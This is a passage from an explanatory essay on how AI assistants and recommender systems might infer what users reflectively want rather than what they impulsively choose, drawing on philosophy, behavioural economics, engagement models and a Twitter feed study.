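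The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is just one more desire, so it needs another source of authority. The user may want to stop liking crisps only because advertisements have made her ashamed of her body. We could ask whether she endorses that wish, then whether she endorses the endorsement, and so on with no natural end. Frankfurt held that she can end the series by identifying decisively with one of her desires, but people can identify decisively with an ideal that somebody else has pressed on them.

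### What she would want if she knew more

Other accounts are based on what a person would want if she were better informed. The economist John Harsanyi defined her "true preferences" as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. The philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information. Both views are attractive because they correct people's mistakes without bringing in anyone else's values.

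Thinking vividly about something can also make a person stop wanting it for a bad reason. Dwelling on what a mouthful of chewed crisps looks like might put the user off them, even though she has learned nothing that counts against eating them.

In 1986 Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want, rather than what the informed version would want for herself. The difference matters because someone who knew everything would not want to read a food label, though her actual self may have good reason to. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids instead.

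The crisps are a harder case than the milk because the user already knows the main facts. She might stop ordering them at midnight if she vividly imagined her health at sixty, but she might keep ordering them if she vividly imagined how much a bag cheers her up after a shift. An informed adviser might well approve of one bag a week but not four.

David Sobel (1994) doubted that anyone could be informed enough to give such advice. To compare whole lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, but knowing some lives this way rules out knowing others. In Sobel's example, an adviser who remembers the alternatives to Amish life can't know how that life feels to an Amish person who knows little of them. Connie Rosati (1995) added that so much information might change a person's character, which would make it unclear why the adviser's opinion should have authority over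 her. For example, a tired nurse who wants crisps need not care that she might find them dull if she had eaten at every restaurant in the world.

A weaker assistant also has trouble applying these accounts, because it knows less than the user does, let alone a fully informed version of her. If it tries to work out what she would want with all the facts, it will in practice use only the facts it has. It would then replace the rice flour with wheat flour, believing that she would want this if she were fully informed. Her choice of rice flour is better evidence of her informed preferences, because she knows about the guest.

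### Counting only some choices

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted to keep choice as the evidence but discard the unreliable choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe how their method works. It separates the objects on offer from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but should not affect its value. In its strict form, the rule is:

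x is better than y for her if she never chooses y when x is also available.

Suppose the crisps would arrive with the same delivery whether she ordered them on Sunday or at midnight. The objects of choice are then a delivery with crisps and one without, and the hour of ordering is an ancillary condition. She chooses one on Sunday and the other at midnight, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow the observer to delete "suspect" choices, those made when something impaired her ability to take in information or carry out her intentions. If tiredness makes the midnight orders suspect, only the Sunday lists remain, and the observer concludes that she prefers the delivery without crisps.

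It is hard to decide which choices are suspect. Tiredness may impair her attention, but hunger may only make crisps more appealing, as it does with any food. On Sunday, after a large lunch, she may also be bad at imagining how she will feel at the end of a late shift, which would make the Sunday list the suspect one.

### Is there a rational shopper underneath?

Infante and colleagues call this general approach preference purification. It involves treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has given evidence that such an agent exists.

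When people's choices are inconsistent, the inconsistency doesn't reveal which choice is wrong. In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had first received the mug as a gift wanted $7.12 to sell it back. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the data don't show that $3.12 is the true value. In another experiment, workers choosing a free snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. The time of delivery didn't change this. Their choices seem irrational, but that doesn't mean they should have picked a healthy snack.

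Infante and colleagues argue that better reasoning wouldn't necessarily make a person's choices consistent, contrary to what a believer in purification might say. They imagine a "SuperReasoner", who has perfect information, intelligence and self-control but otherwise feels exactly as an ordinary man called Joe does. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows precisely how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be. If those facts don't determine which is better overall, he can also take whichever is at the front without making an error in reasoning.

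The preferences a real person reaches by reflecting can also depend on how they reflect. Savage, the statistician behind the standard formula for expected utility, once noticed that two of his own choices violated his theory. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble that would probably pay the same but might pay $2,500,000 or nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. After redescribing the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, he reversed the second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. He could have become consistent by reversing the first preference instead.

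Purification has defenders. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a preference as a judgement about which option is better, all things considered, and the position of a cake on a counter can't be a reason in such a judgement. He also says that satisfying preferences is evidence of well-being but does not constitute it. *On the Econ within* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) acknowledges that Hausman does not fully endorse the programme it criticises. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together, which requires no inner agent. But coherence alone can't settle the case of the crisps, because the user could make her choices fit together either by giving them up at midnight or by adding them on Sunday.

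The critics accept purification in easy cases. If two suppliers sell identical electricity and someone picks the more expensive tariff, she has probably made a mistake. They also allow an analyst to turn inconsistent choices into a single ranking, as long as no one treats it as a discovery about the person. An assistant has to choose something to buy, so it may need a working ranking of this kind.

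### Preferences made on the spot

If the user doesn't already have a complete ranking, asking her for one may partly create it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. More people favour a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Choosing something can also raise a person's opinion of it, mostly when her initial preference was weak or uncertain.

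The user might therefore honestly say yes both to "Do you want to eat fewer crisps?" and to "Do you want to keep a treat for after late shifts?" This is hard to reconcile with the assistance game's assumption that the user already knows her own utility function. Armstrong (2016) objects in *What does an imperfect agent want?* that people don't have access to a true reward function. He adds that defining preferences by people's answers avoids this assumption but gives an AI a reason to manipulate the answers.

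Some considered judgements are steadier than this evidence suggests. *Taking the New Year's Resolution Test seriously* (Grubiak, Isoni and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 240 people in the UK about self-control and spontaneity. Half first recalled a meal they had enjoyed, and the other half recalled an effort they had made for their health. The two groups then gave almost the same answers, averaging 4.06 and 4.08 on a seven-point scale where higher scores favour self-control. The survey tested general attitudes in a calm moment, so it doesn't show that people's views would be as steady when faced with tempting food.

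### A good assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that preferences are the wrong target. In its model, a person first evaluates her options by separate standards, such as health, comfort and cost. She then weighs these against each other where she can, and finally decides. Her preference results from this weighing, and the weights may differ from one occasion to another. A ranking of her options alone also omits her reasons, which the assistant needs to predict what she would endorse in a new situation.

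Informed preferences can guide an assistant only in some cases. If a user's wants change because she learns a fact, the assistant can aim at what she would want once she knew it. But people's values also change when they take up a new way of life or adapt to harsh or addictive surroundings, and then neither the old values nor the new ones are simply better informed.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that assistants follow the norms of their role instead. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what its user wants and does not pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It respects the values behind her requests, lets those values change without manipulating them, and considers other people. They argue that current training already works somewhat like this, because the people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than saying what they personally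 want.

Under this proposal, the assistant might buy the crisps for now and ask her on a calm afternoon how she would like it to handle items she adds at midnight. The proposal's weakness is that people disagree about what a good assistant does. One user may picture a discreet butler and another a strict coach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave society to agree on the standards, and their assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. They also list grocery shopping among the narrow tasks where a single reward function can be adequate, because people usually know how to trade quality against cost, though the crisps example suggests that shopping can also raise wider questions about how someone wants to live.

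### Whose ideal is it?

An assistant that drops the crisps for the user's own good risks paternalism, which means overriding her judgement of her own good because someone else thinks it is mistaken. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein tried to avoid this charge by aiming to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden (2016) argues in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that they switch between two meanings of that phrase. Sometimes they mean what a person would choose with full information, unlimited ability and perfect self-control, and sometimes what she actually endorses, even while she acts against it.

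The story of Thaler's dinner party fits the second meaning. His guests were eating so many cashews that they would have spoiled their dinner, so he took the bowl to the kitchen, and they thanked him. It is fair to say they wanted him to take it away. A man who eats fatty food for years, believing it is harmless, fits only the first meaning, because an expert may be right that he is mistaken but the man himself doesn't think so.

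Sugden also imagines Jane, who knows what dieticians advise and still chooses cake over fruit. She might say that she can't resist the cake. But she might equally say that she loves sweet food and doesn't want to live to a great age, that she will change her diet in a few years, or that she doesn't believe in obsessing over resolutions. Several of these answers may involve bad reasoning. She admits to acting against her own judgement only in the first answer, and Sugden guesses that few people would give that answer.

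The evidence suggests that both kinds of case are common. Grubiak and colleagues cite a study by Liam Delaney and Leonhard Lades in which 142 people reported 2,059 desires from the previous day. About 69% of the desires conflicted with one of the person's goals. People didn't try to resist 44% of these conflicting desires. They tried to resist the other 56% and failed about a third of the time, so roughly 20% of conflicts ended in a failure of self-control, or about two per person per day. People made no attempt to resist more than twice as often as they tried and failed.

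The survey by Grubiak and colleagues found similarly mixed attitudes. People rated how well statements described them on a seven-point scale. They gave an average of 4.79 to "In life it's important to be able to resist temptation" and 5.87 to a statement that occasional treats are an important source of happiness, even if bad for their health. Most leaned slightly towards self-control in everyday matters, but a large minority leaned the other way. The sample was not representative, so these figures don't show how common each attitude is in the population.

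Stated ideals can also mislead. In *What I Really, Really Want*, Engelen and Ivanković count skipping a run as a failure to satisfy true preferences if the person is really committed to a healthier life. But people may say they want to eat better without that commitment, because a partner keeps mentioning it or because it sounds good.

Three shoppers might place the same orders as the user and tell the assistant that they want to eat better. The first resents her desire for crisps even as she orders them. The second enjoys crisps and would defend eating them, because by "better" she meant more vegetables at dinner. The third was only repeating what her sister says. The table shows what each case implies.

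| Account | Resents the crisps | Defends the crisps | Repeats her sister's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice is the only evidence | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| Second-order volitions | Leave out | Buy | Buy, unless she has made the ideal her own |
| Informed desire | Leave out, unless more information would reconcile her to them | Buy, unless more information would put her off | Depends on what she would want after thinking for herself |
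| Only choices in suitable conditions | Leave out if midnight choices are suspect, otherwise no ranking | The same | The same |
| Norms of a good assistant | Ask how to handle midnight orders | Buy | Buy without a lecture |

An assistant using either of the two accounts based only on choices must treat all three women alike, because their orders are the same. The other accounts allow it to distinguish the women, but only if it has evidence beyond their orders.

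### What an assistant could observe

Midnight orders don't help to distinguish a resented craving from a welcome treat if both would produce them equally often. What a shopper does the next morning might. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. It assumes that someone who resents the crisps removes them from the basket on 30% of mornings after ordering them, and that someone who welcomes them does so on 5%. One removal raises the probability of resentment to

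0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.86

Mornings when she leaves them in also count, so two removals in ten mornings give a probability of only 0.76. These percentages are invented, and a real assistant would need a basis for its own. It would also be making the normative assumption that the morning decision expresses her considered view, which it can't confirm from the baskets.

Plans are similarly useful because people often make them away from the temptation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour giving more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation, and the Sunday list probably took more thought than a midnight tap. But the time of day when the workers chose their snacks for a week ahead still influenced what they chose, so a plan also reflects the planner's mood. An assistant could give more weight to a plan that she repeats when hungry and when full, and after late shifts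 and on days off.

Regret can be hard to interpret. The dinner guests' thanks for the removal of the cashews were good evidence because they were immediate and unprompted, but guilt about crisps might mean that she wants to eat fewer of them or just to feel less guilty. In the survey by Grubiak and colleagues, people gave "I wish I felt less bad about lazing around" an average of 4.26 out of seven. They gave only 2.71 to a statement that they often regret ordering desserts in restaurants, so an assistant shouldn't assume that regret follows every indulgence.

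A commitment is stronger evidence when the user gives up money or freedom to limit what she does later, as when she pays more per gram for small bags or asks the assistant to close the basket at nine each evening. This is harder to do for show than saying that she wants to eat better. Some apparent commitments have other explanations, though. People often buy gym memberships when paying for each visit would be cheaper. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, who studied this, think people do it mainly because they overestimate how often they will go, rather than to commit themselves to going.

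The rules people set themselves are more informative than general ideals because they specify what should happen and when. An assistant can infer from "No crisps on weeknights" that crisps on Saturday are acceptable, but it can't infer that from "I want to eat better". Breaking the rule once is weak evidence that the user no longer endorses it. If she restates it the next morning, she probably still does. If she breaks it for a month without comment, she may have changed her mind or just given up, and the assistant would have to ask which.

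Second thoughts after new information come closest to what Harsanyi and Railton had in mind. Suppose a blood pressure reading worries her and she stops ordering crisps. If she still isn't ordering them two months later, the change probably reflects more than momentary alarm. The information has to be accurate, and if the assistant chose it to change her mind, it would be partly observing its own influence. New information can also lead her to choose crisps, as when her doctor says her diet is fine and she starts putting a bag on the Sunday list.

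## Why does an assistant that learns from choices end up serving cravings?

A user buys things much more often than she makes plans, sets rules or has second thoughts. An assistant that learns from everything she does will therefore learn mostly from choices she makes when the crisps are within reach, and those choices are the poorest guide to what she would endorse.

### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. The usual formula multiplies everything later than now by a single factor, β:

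value of an option = utility now + β × (sum of later utilities)

A β of 1 means no bias. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) traces the formula to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). The full formula also discounts each period slightly more than the one before, which hardly matters over a day or two.

Suppose a bag of crisps gives the user 5 units of pleasure now and costs her 8 tomorrow, when she feels sluggish and annoyed with herself. Her β is 0.5. The same bag then has two values, depending on when she considers it:

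at the cupboard: 5 − 0.5 × 8 = +1

a day ahead: 0.5 × (5 − 8) = −1.5

She eats the crisps at midnight, but would have declined them if asked the day before. Her tastes are the same both times. The day before, she gives half weight to both the pleasure and the downside, but at the cupboard she gives the pleasure full weight because it is immediate.

An assistant that treats her midnight choice as sound will conclude that crisps are good for her, and more data will make it more confident. If she follows the noisy-choice rule with λ = 1, applied to what the crisps seem worth at the time, she eats an available bag on 73% of nights. An assistant that has the right λ but ignores present bias will infer a utility of +1 from that rate, when the true utility, counting both days in full, is −3.

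The assistant could correct this by using the choices she makes a day ahead. By the same rule, she would order crisps for the next day only 18% of the time, and no single utility can produce both 73% and 18%. The assistant can't work out β from these two rates, because a user with a β of 0.75, a pleasure of 10 and a cost of 12 would order crisps at the same rates. But eating the crisps would leave that user worse off too, so the assistant can learn that they are bad for its own user without knowing how biased she is. This assumes that she would enjoy them equally at both times, which may be false if she is hungrier at midnight.

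The assistant can also destroy this evidence. Suppose it replaces every bag she finishes and adds one more so she never runs out. She no longer decides in advance whether to have crisps in the house, because the assistant has already ordered them. She eats more because there are more to eat, the assistant records higher demand, and it buys more the next week. Its records would look much the same for someone who loves crisps and for someone who wishes there were none in the house.

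Recommenders also learn from behaviour they have helped produce. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a platform that showed users videos of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the recommender then showed more celebrity content, though the researchers think it had picked up on a taste it had previously missed.

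### The route past the doughnut shop

Sometimes the way a person reaches a choice shows whether she wanted it or gave in to it. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer people's tastes and biases together from their routes to a place to eat. The example is set on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One branch is slightly nearer to the starting point, and the other is on the shortest route to the café.

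Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, reaches the second doughnut shop and goes in. This is a poor plan whatever she wants. If she wanted a doughnut, the other branch was nearer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

Present bias can explain her route. Suppose a doughnut gives her 6 at once and takes away 4 later, the café gives her 6 later, and her β is 0.5. When she sets out, both meals are in the future, so the café scores 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the doughnut scores 0.5 × (6 − 4) = 1. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut scores 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4, while the café still scores 3. Evans and colleagues use a discount that grows gradually with delay instead of a single β, but her preference reverses in the same way.

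Her route also puts bounds on how much she values the café. With these numbers, she would not have set out for the café if it were worth less than 2, and she would have walked past the doughnuts if the café were worth more than 8. So the assistant can infer from this trip that she prefers the café, even though she ended up with a doughnut.

Economists call Alice naive because she expects to stick to her plan. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own lapses. She takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the doughnut shop. As with the rice flour, an observer who doesn't know her reason would misread the choice. A navigation assistant that compared routes only by length would treat the detour as a mistake and send her past the doughnuts.

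The program simulates how many possible people would walk. They differ in their tastes, beliefs, reliability and present bias, and in whether they are naive or sophisticated. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is given the observed route. In one test, the same person went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by Beth's detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and could account for the café trip only as random noise.

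Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café. This is close to 0.59, but the margin of error is seven points, so it could also be an even split. The comparison suggests that people don't simply count visits, since counting would have led most of them to choose doughnuts.

People's explanations also depended on what they already knew about the person. In one experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the person liked the café. They then rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing this evidence. They more often suggested that the person had a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or that she preferred one branch to the other. The program's three most likely explanations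 were the same as theirs.

A weaker assistant that sees a single odd route should therefore consider missing information at least as seriously as a craving.

### Two selves in one session

An assistant can end up serving cravings even if its designer isn't greedy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) study a platform designed only to make its users happy, but which can observe only how long they stay. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

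In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each video, the impulsive self automatically plays the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

While the user still wants to watch, each video is worth v on average to her reflective self. By watching it, she gives up W, the value of what she could have done instead. After each video, she still wants more with probability q.

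A session therefore has two phases. In the first, she watches videos she wants, on average 1/(1 − q) of them, and gains v − W from each. In the second, she has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going, for an average of p/(1 − p) more videos. She gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

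The second phase makes the session longer but lowers its value. If the total value would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app.

The table shows the effect of making content more moreish when v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5.

| Moreishness p | Average videos per session | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

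As the platform raises p, measured engagement keeps rising until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that keeps her watching longest has no net value to her.

The platform can't detect the problem from the length of her sessions. An average of five videos could mean that p is 0.75 and the session is worth 1 to her. It could also mean that p is 0 and q is 0.8, in which case she wanted every video and the session is worth 10.

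### When more engagement means less value

Moreish content can be good for the user, because tempting videos may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of a video rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + 2p, and the other numbers stay the same. The best p for the user is then 0.5, which gives her an average of three videos worth 5 in total, compared with 4 if nothing were tempting. Engagement keeps rising until p reaches about 0.88, when she watches between nine and ten videos per session and gains nothing.

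Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for the user than some other content the platform could show, then either it is more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less value per video. If it is no more moreish, the longer sessions must come from a higher q, meaning that she wants to watch more videos. Her total value can then be lower only if each video is worth less to her.

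The second reason applies even when the user has no craving. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch all of a ten-part series when two short videos would have been enough. If p = 0 and W = 1, two videos worth 3 each give her a net value of 4, while ten worth 1.2 each give her 2.

Engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Suppose p is never above a, and v is always within b of some typical value v₀. The user's loss from a platform that maximises engagement is then at most

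2b × T + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the average session length with the content that is best for her. If a = 0.05, b = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 2, she loses at most 0.56. If a is 0.5, the limit is 3.5, which is little protection when the best she could get is about 4. A platform could therefore rely on engagement for content that resembles salad, but not for content that resembles crisps.

A platform needs other evidence to find out which kind of content it has. It could insert a break, which lets the reflective self decide whether to continue. Someone who still wants to watch will carry on, so if many people leave at the break, the content is probably moreish. The platform could also track how many people visit, because longer sessions among fewer people are a warning sign. It can survey people about how much of their time on the app they regret, but minimising regret would be a bad goal,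 since people who never open the app have no such time to regret.

Adding options also makes a page more likely to trigger the user's impulsive self. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of doing so, a page of five has a 67% chance. A platform that sets the number of thumbnails to maximize engagement tends to show more than is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues found an exception.

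The model leaves out habit, because each video is independent of the last and the user never changes. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which critics of preference purification would dispute.

### Predicting behaviour and inferring what is behind it

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that learns what its owner likes from what she eats. It always restocks the milk, and it introduces her to foods she turns out to enjoy. But she can't stop eating Doritos once they are in front of her, so she has always kept only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces these with large bags, then orders more of them.

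The pantry's maker earns nothing from the Doritos and wants her to be happy enough to recommend the pantry to her friends. The pantry also predicts what she will eat very accurately. It fails because its maker promised that it would learn her preferences, and it learned only what she eats. The small bags had the same purpose as Beth's detour, but the pantry treated them as a supply that kept running out.

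Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem because the goal depends on a mental state, but the data record only behaviour, so someone has to infer the mental state from the behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine crew can calculate distance from the time an echo takes only because physicists know how sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Without that theory, more echoes would not help. Similarly, more data on what people eat improves predictions of what they will eat, but it doesn't show which foods they are glad to have eaten.

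This is consistent with Mindermann and Armstrong's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, but it leaves more room for hope because it treats psychology as a source of the missing assumptions. The problem extends beyond cravings. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, so a program trained to predict their diagnoses will learn to copy some of the mistakes they make when tired.

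One proposed remedy is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. If people often click on a type of article but rarely finish it or comment on it, the clicks may be impulsive. The more deliberate behaviours are less biased but not free of bias, so a designer would still need a theory of impulse to estimate the unbiased choice.

Another approach is to survey a small group and apply the results widely. For example, a survey might find that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while teenage athletes have few regrets. A pantry could apply these findings to owners who never took the survey. This would help on average, but it could be wrong about a particular 50-year-old who doesn't regret eating more.

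The most modest proposal suits a weaker assistant best. The pantry would keep supplying fruit and vegetables as usual, but allow for several possible reasons why the user eats Doritos. It could remain unsure whether the reason is a craving, as long as it didn't keep ordering more on the assumption that it isn't. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that nobody yet has a formal method for combining psychological models with machine learning to solve such problems for each individual.

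### How far ahead the user must look

A user who knows that her assistant learns from her choices could use them to influence it, for example by refusing crisps tonight so that fewer arrive next week. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead she would have to look for this to be worthwhile.

In this model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines for how long. In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her, and she listens longer when they come on. The music service is designed to maximise listening time. Suppose so many other people want that singer's songs that the service plays them by default.

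If she refuses the singer once, she loses some enjoyment now, but the service learns what kind of listener she is and plays calm music from then on. Let γ be the factor by which she discounts each further step into the future. Refusing is better than never refusing if γ × r(calm) is greater than r(singer), where r is her reward from each kind of music. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead she takes into account:

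horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 5, she needs to look only two steps ahead to see that correcting the service is worthwhile. If the singer is worth 9, she needs to look ten steps ahead. The closer the two rewards are, the further ahead she must look, because each wrong song loses her only a little. A far-sighted listener accepts a one-time loss to correct the service, while a short-sighted one accepts the singer every time and her small losses keep adding up.

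Shirali's formula doesn't include present bias. Present bias makes steering harder because the user gives up some reward now and benefits only later. With rewards of 10 and 9 and a β of 0.5, the required horizon rises from 10 steps to 19. People with the strongest cravings are therefore the least likely to correct a system that serves those cravings.

A small, slightly costly signal can help, such as a button that says she isn't interested. If pressing it costs her c, the condition becomes

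horizon > (r(calm) − k × r(singer) + c) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

Here k is how long she listens to calm music on average, divided by how long she listens to the singer. If she listens to the singer for twice as long, k is 0.5. With rewards of 10 and 9 and a cost of 0.5, the required horizon falls from ten steps to six.

Without the button, she can reveal her preference only by giving up the singer's songs. If she can press it, she can still accept just under half of them, which is few enough that the service gains nothing by playing them. One assumption of the model is that people who want the singer won't press the button.

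Shirali proves these results mathematically and does not test them on people. The model assumes that the user knows her own rewards and that the system knows how each type of user behaves. A weaker shopping assistant might treat one refusal of crisps as a slip and order them again. A button marked "don't restock this" would be clearer than a refusal, and the user could press it when the crisps are not tempting her.

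### Inferring value from return visits

Designers could also reduce the burden on users by learning from whether people come back rather than how long they stay, as Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose in *System-2 Recommenders*. The idea is that useful content will still bring people back next week, while junk may bring them back only that evening.

In the two-self model, the user either keeps visiting or quits completely. Agarwal and colleagues instead let her rate of visits rise and fall with her experiences. Each visit adds to the rate of later visits, and after a time s the addition is

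A × d₁ × exp(−d₁ × s) + B × d₂ × exp(−d₂ × s)

A depends on how moreish the content of that visit was for her, and B on how valuable it was. The impulsive pull fades at rate d₁, and the pull from value at rate d₂. The key assumption is that d₁ is larger, so the impulsive pull fades faster. In most of the simulations, d₁ is 4 and d₂ is 1. After one unit of time, about 2% of the impulsive pull is left, compared with 37% of the pull from value. The platform can use this difference in timing to estimate the two pulls separately, then recommend whatever is most valuable to her.

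Agarwal and colleagues prove that this works with enough data if several conditions hold. The two pulls must fade at different speeds, the user must see sufficiently varied content, and what the platform shows her must not depend on when she visited before. A recommender that updates its feed after each visit would break the last condition.

The paper tests the method only on simulated users who behave exactly as the model assumes. The method achieved the highest value possible there. Recommending by both pulls combined, the paper's stand-in for engagement, achieved only about half as much, even when the two pulls conflicted only slightly. The method could not separate the pulls when they faded at the same speed.

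It also needs a lot of data. In one test, Agarwal and colleagues used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each, all from one simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users, but a platform that did this would learn what the group values and could miss how one member differs.

The proof shows only that a platform with unlimited data can separate a fast pull from a slow one. Calling the slow pull "value" is a normative assumption, and cravings can also last. Someone who has bought crisps after late shifts for ten years, for example, has the same return pattern as a satisfied customer. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour, in which people may keep returning regardless of their experience.

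They expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on average, and cite evidence that people tend to stay with services they find useful. But return visits and time spent may not be very different signals. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people on one platform came back sooner after longer sessions, across all nine session lengths it compared, from 2 to 38 minutes. The data are observational, so keen users may both stay longer and return sooner. The return times also differed by only a few hours, and under Agarwal and colleagues' model, some of those quick returns would be due to impulse.

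Platforms want people to come back because sustained engagement typically brings more growth and revenue than short-term interactions, though data on it are much sparser than data on clicks (*Save, Revisit, Retain*, 2025). Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could maximise its number of daily users with moreish content, because impulse also brings people back.

Return visits would help a shopping assistant even less. Its user comes back every week because she needs groceries, whether or not she was glad about the crisps.

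## What is the evidence that learning from choices works against users?

The smart pantry and the two-self model show how learning from choices could fail people, but not how often it does. Most of the evidence from real people comes from social media feeds and chat assistants, and none of it measures reflective preference directly. Researchers compare what a system learned from people's choices with another sign of what they want, such as a survey answer, a list of their values or later regret, which can also be wrong.

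### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting how each user would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users wanted the tweets this ranking selected. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data.

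In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in mixed order. For each tweet, they reported how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The newest tweets are a useful comparison because they reflect whom people chose to follow. If a feed were angry only because its user follows angry people, the newest tweets would be just as angry.

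The table shows the difference between the ranked tweets and the newest ones in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wanted to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

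Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the newest tweets first, so the ranked feed was better by revealed preference. But people's stated preferences favored it only barely overall, and went against it for political tweets. The small overall preference (+0.06) is still evidence against the idea that engagement ranking works against users in general. The ranked tweets also made readers slightly happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

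#### A side effect of asking

Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preference, picking the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty that person had judged. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common.

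A small change avoided this. People could answer only yes, no or indifferent, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility towards the other side fell sharply, and readers did not see more tweets from their own side than before. By the users' own answers, they were no worse off, because the change only swapped tweets they had rated equally.

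The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they had only twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Answering a question about a tweet takes more thought than lingering on it, but the answer is still a quick judgement, and these participants made about twenty in a row. Someone who says no to a tweet from the other side might decide on reflection that she ought to know what the other side thinks.

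### Angry replies

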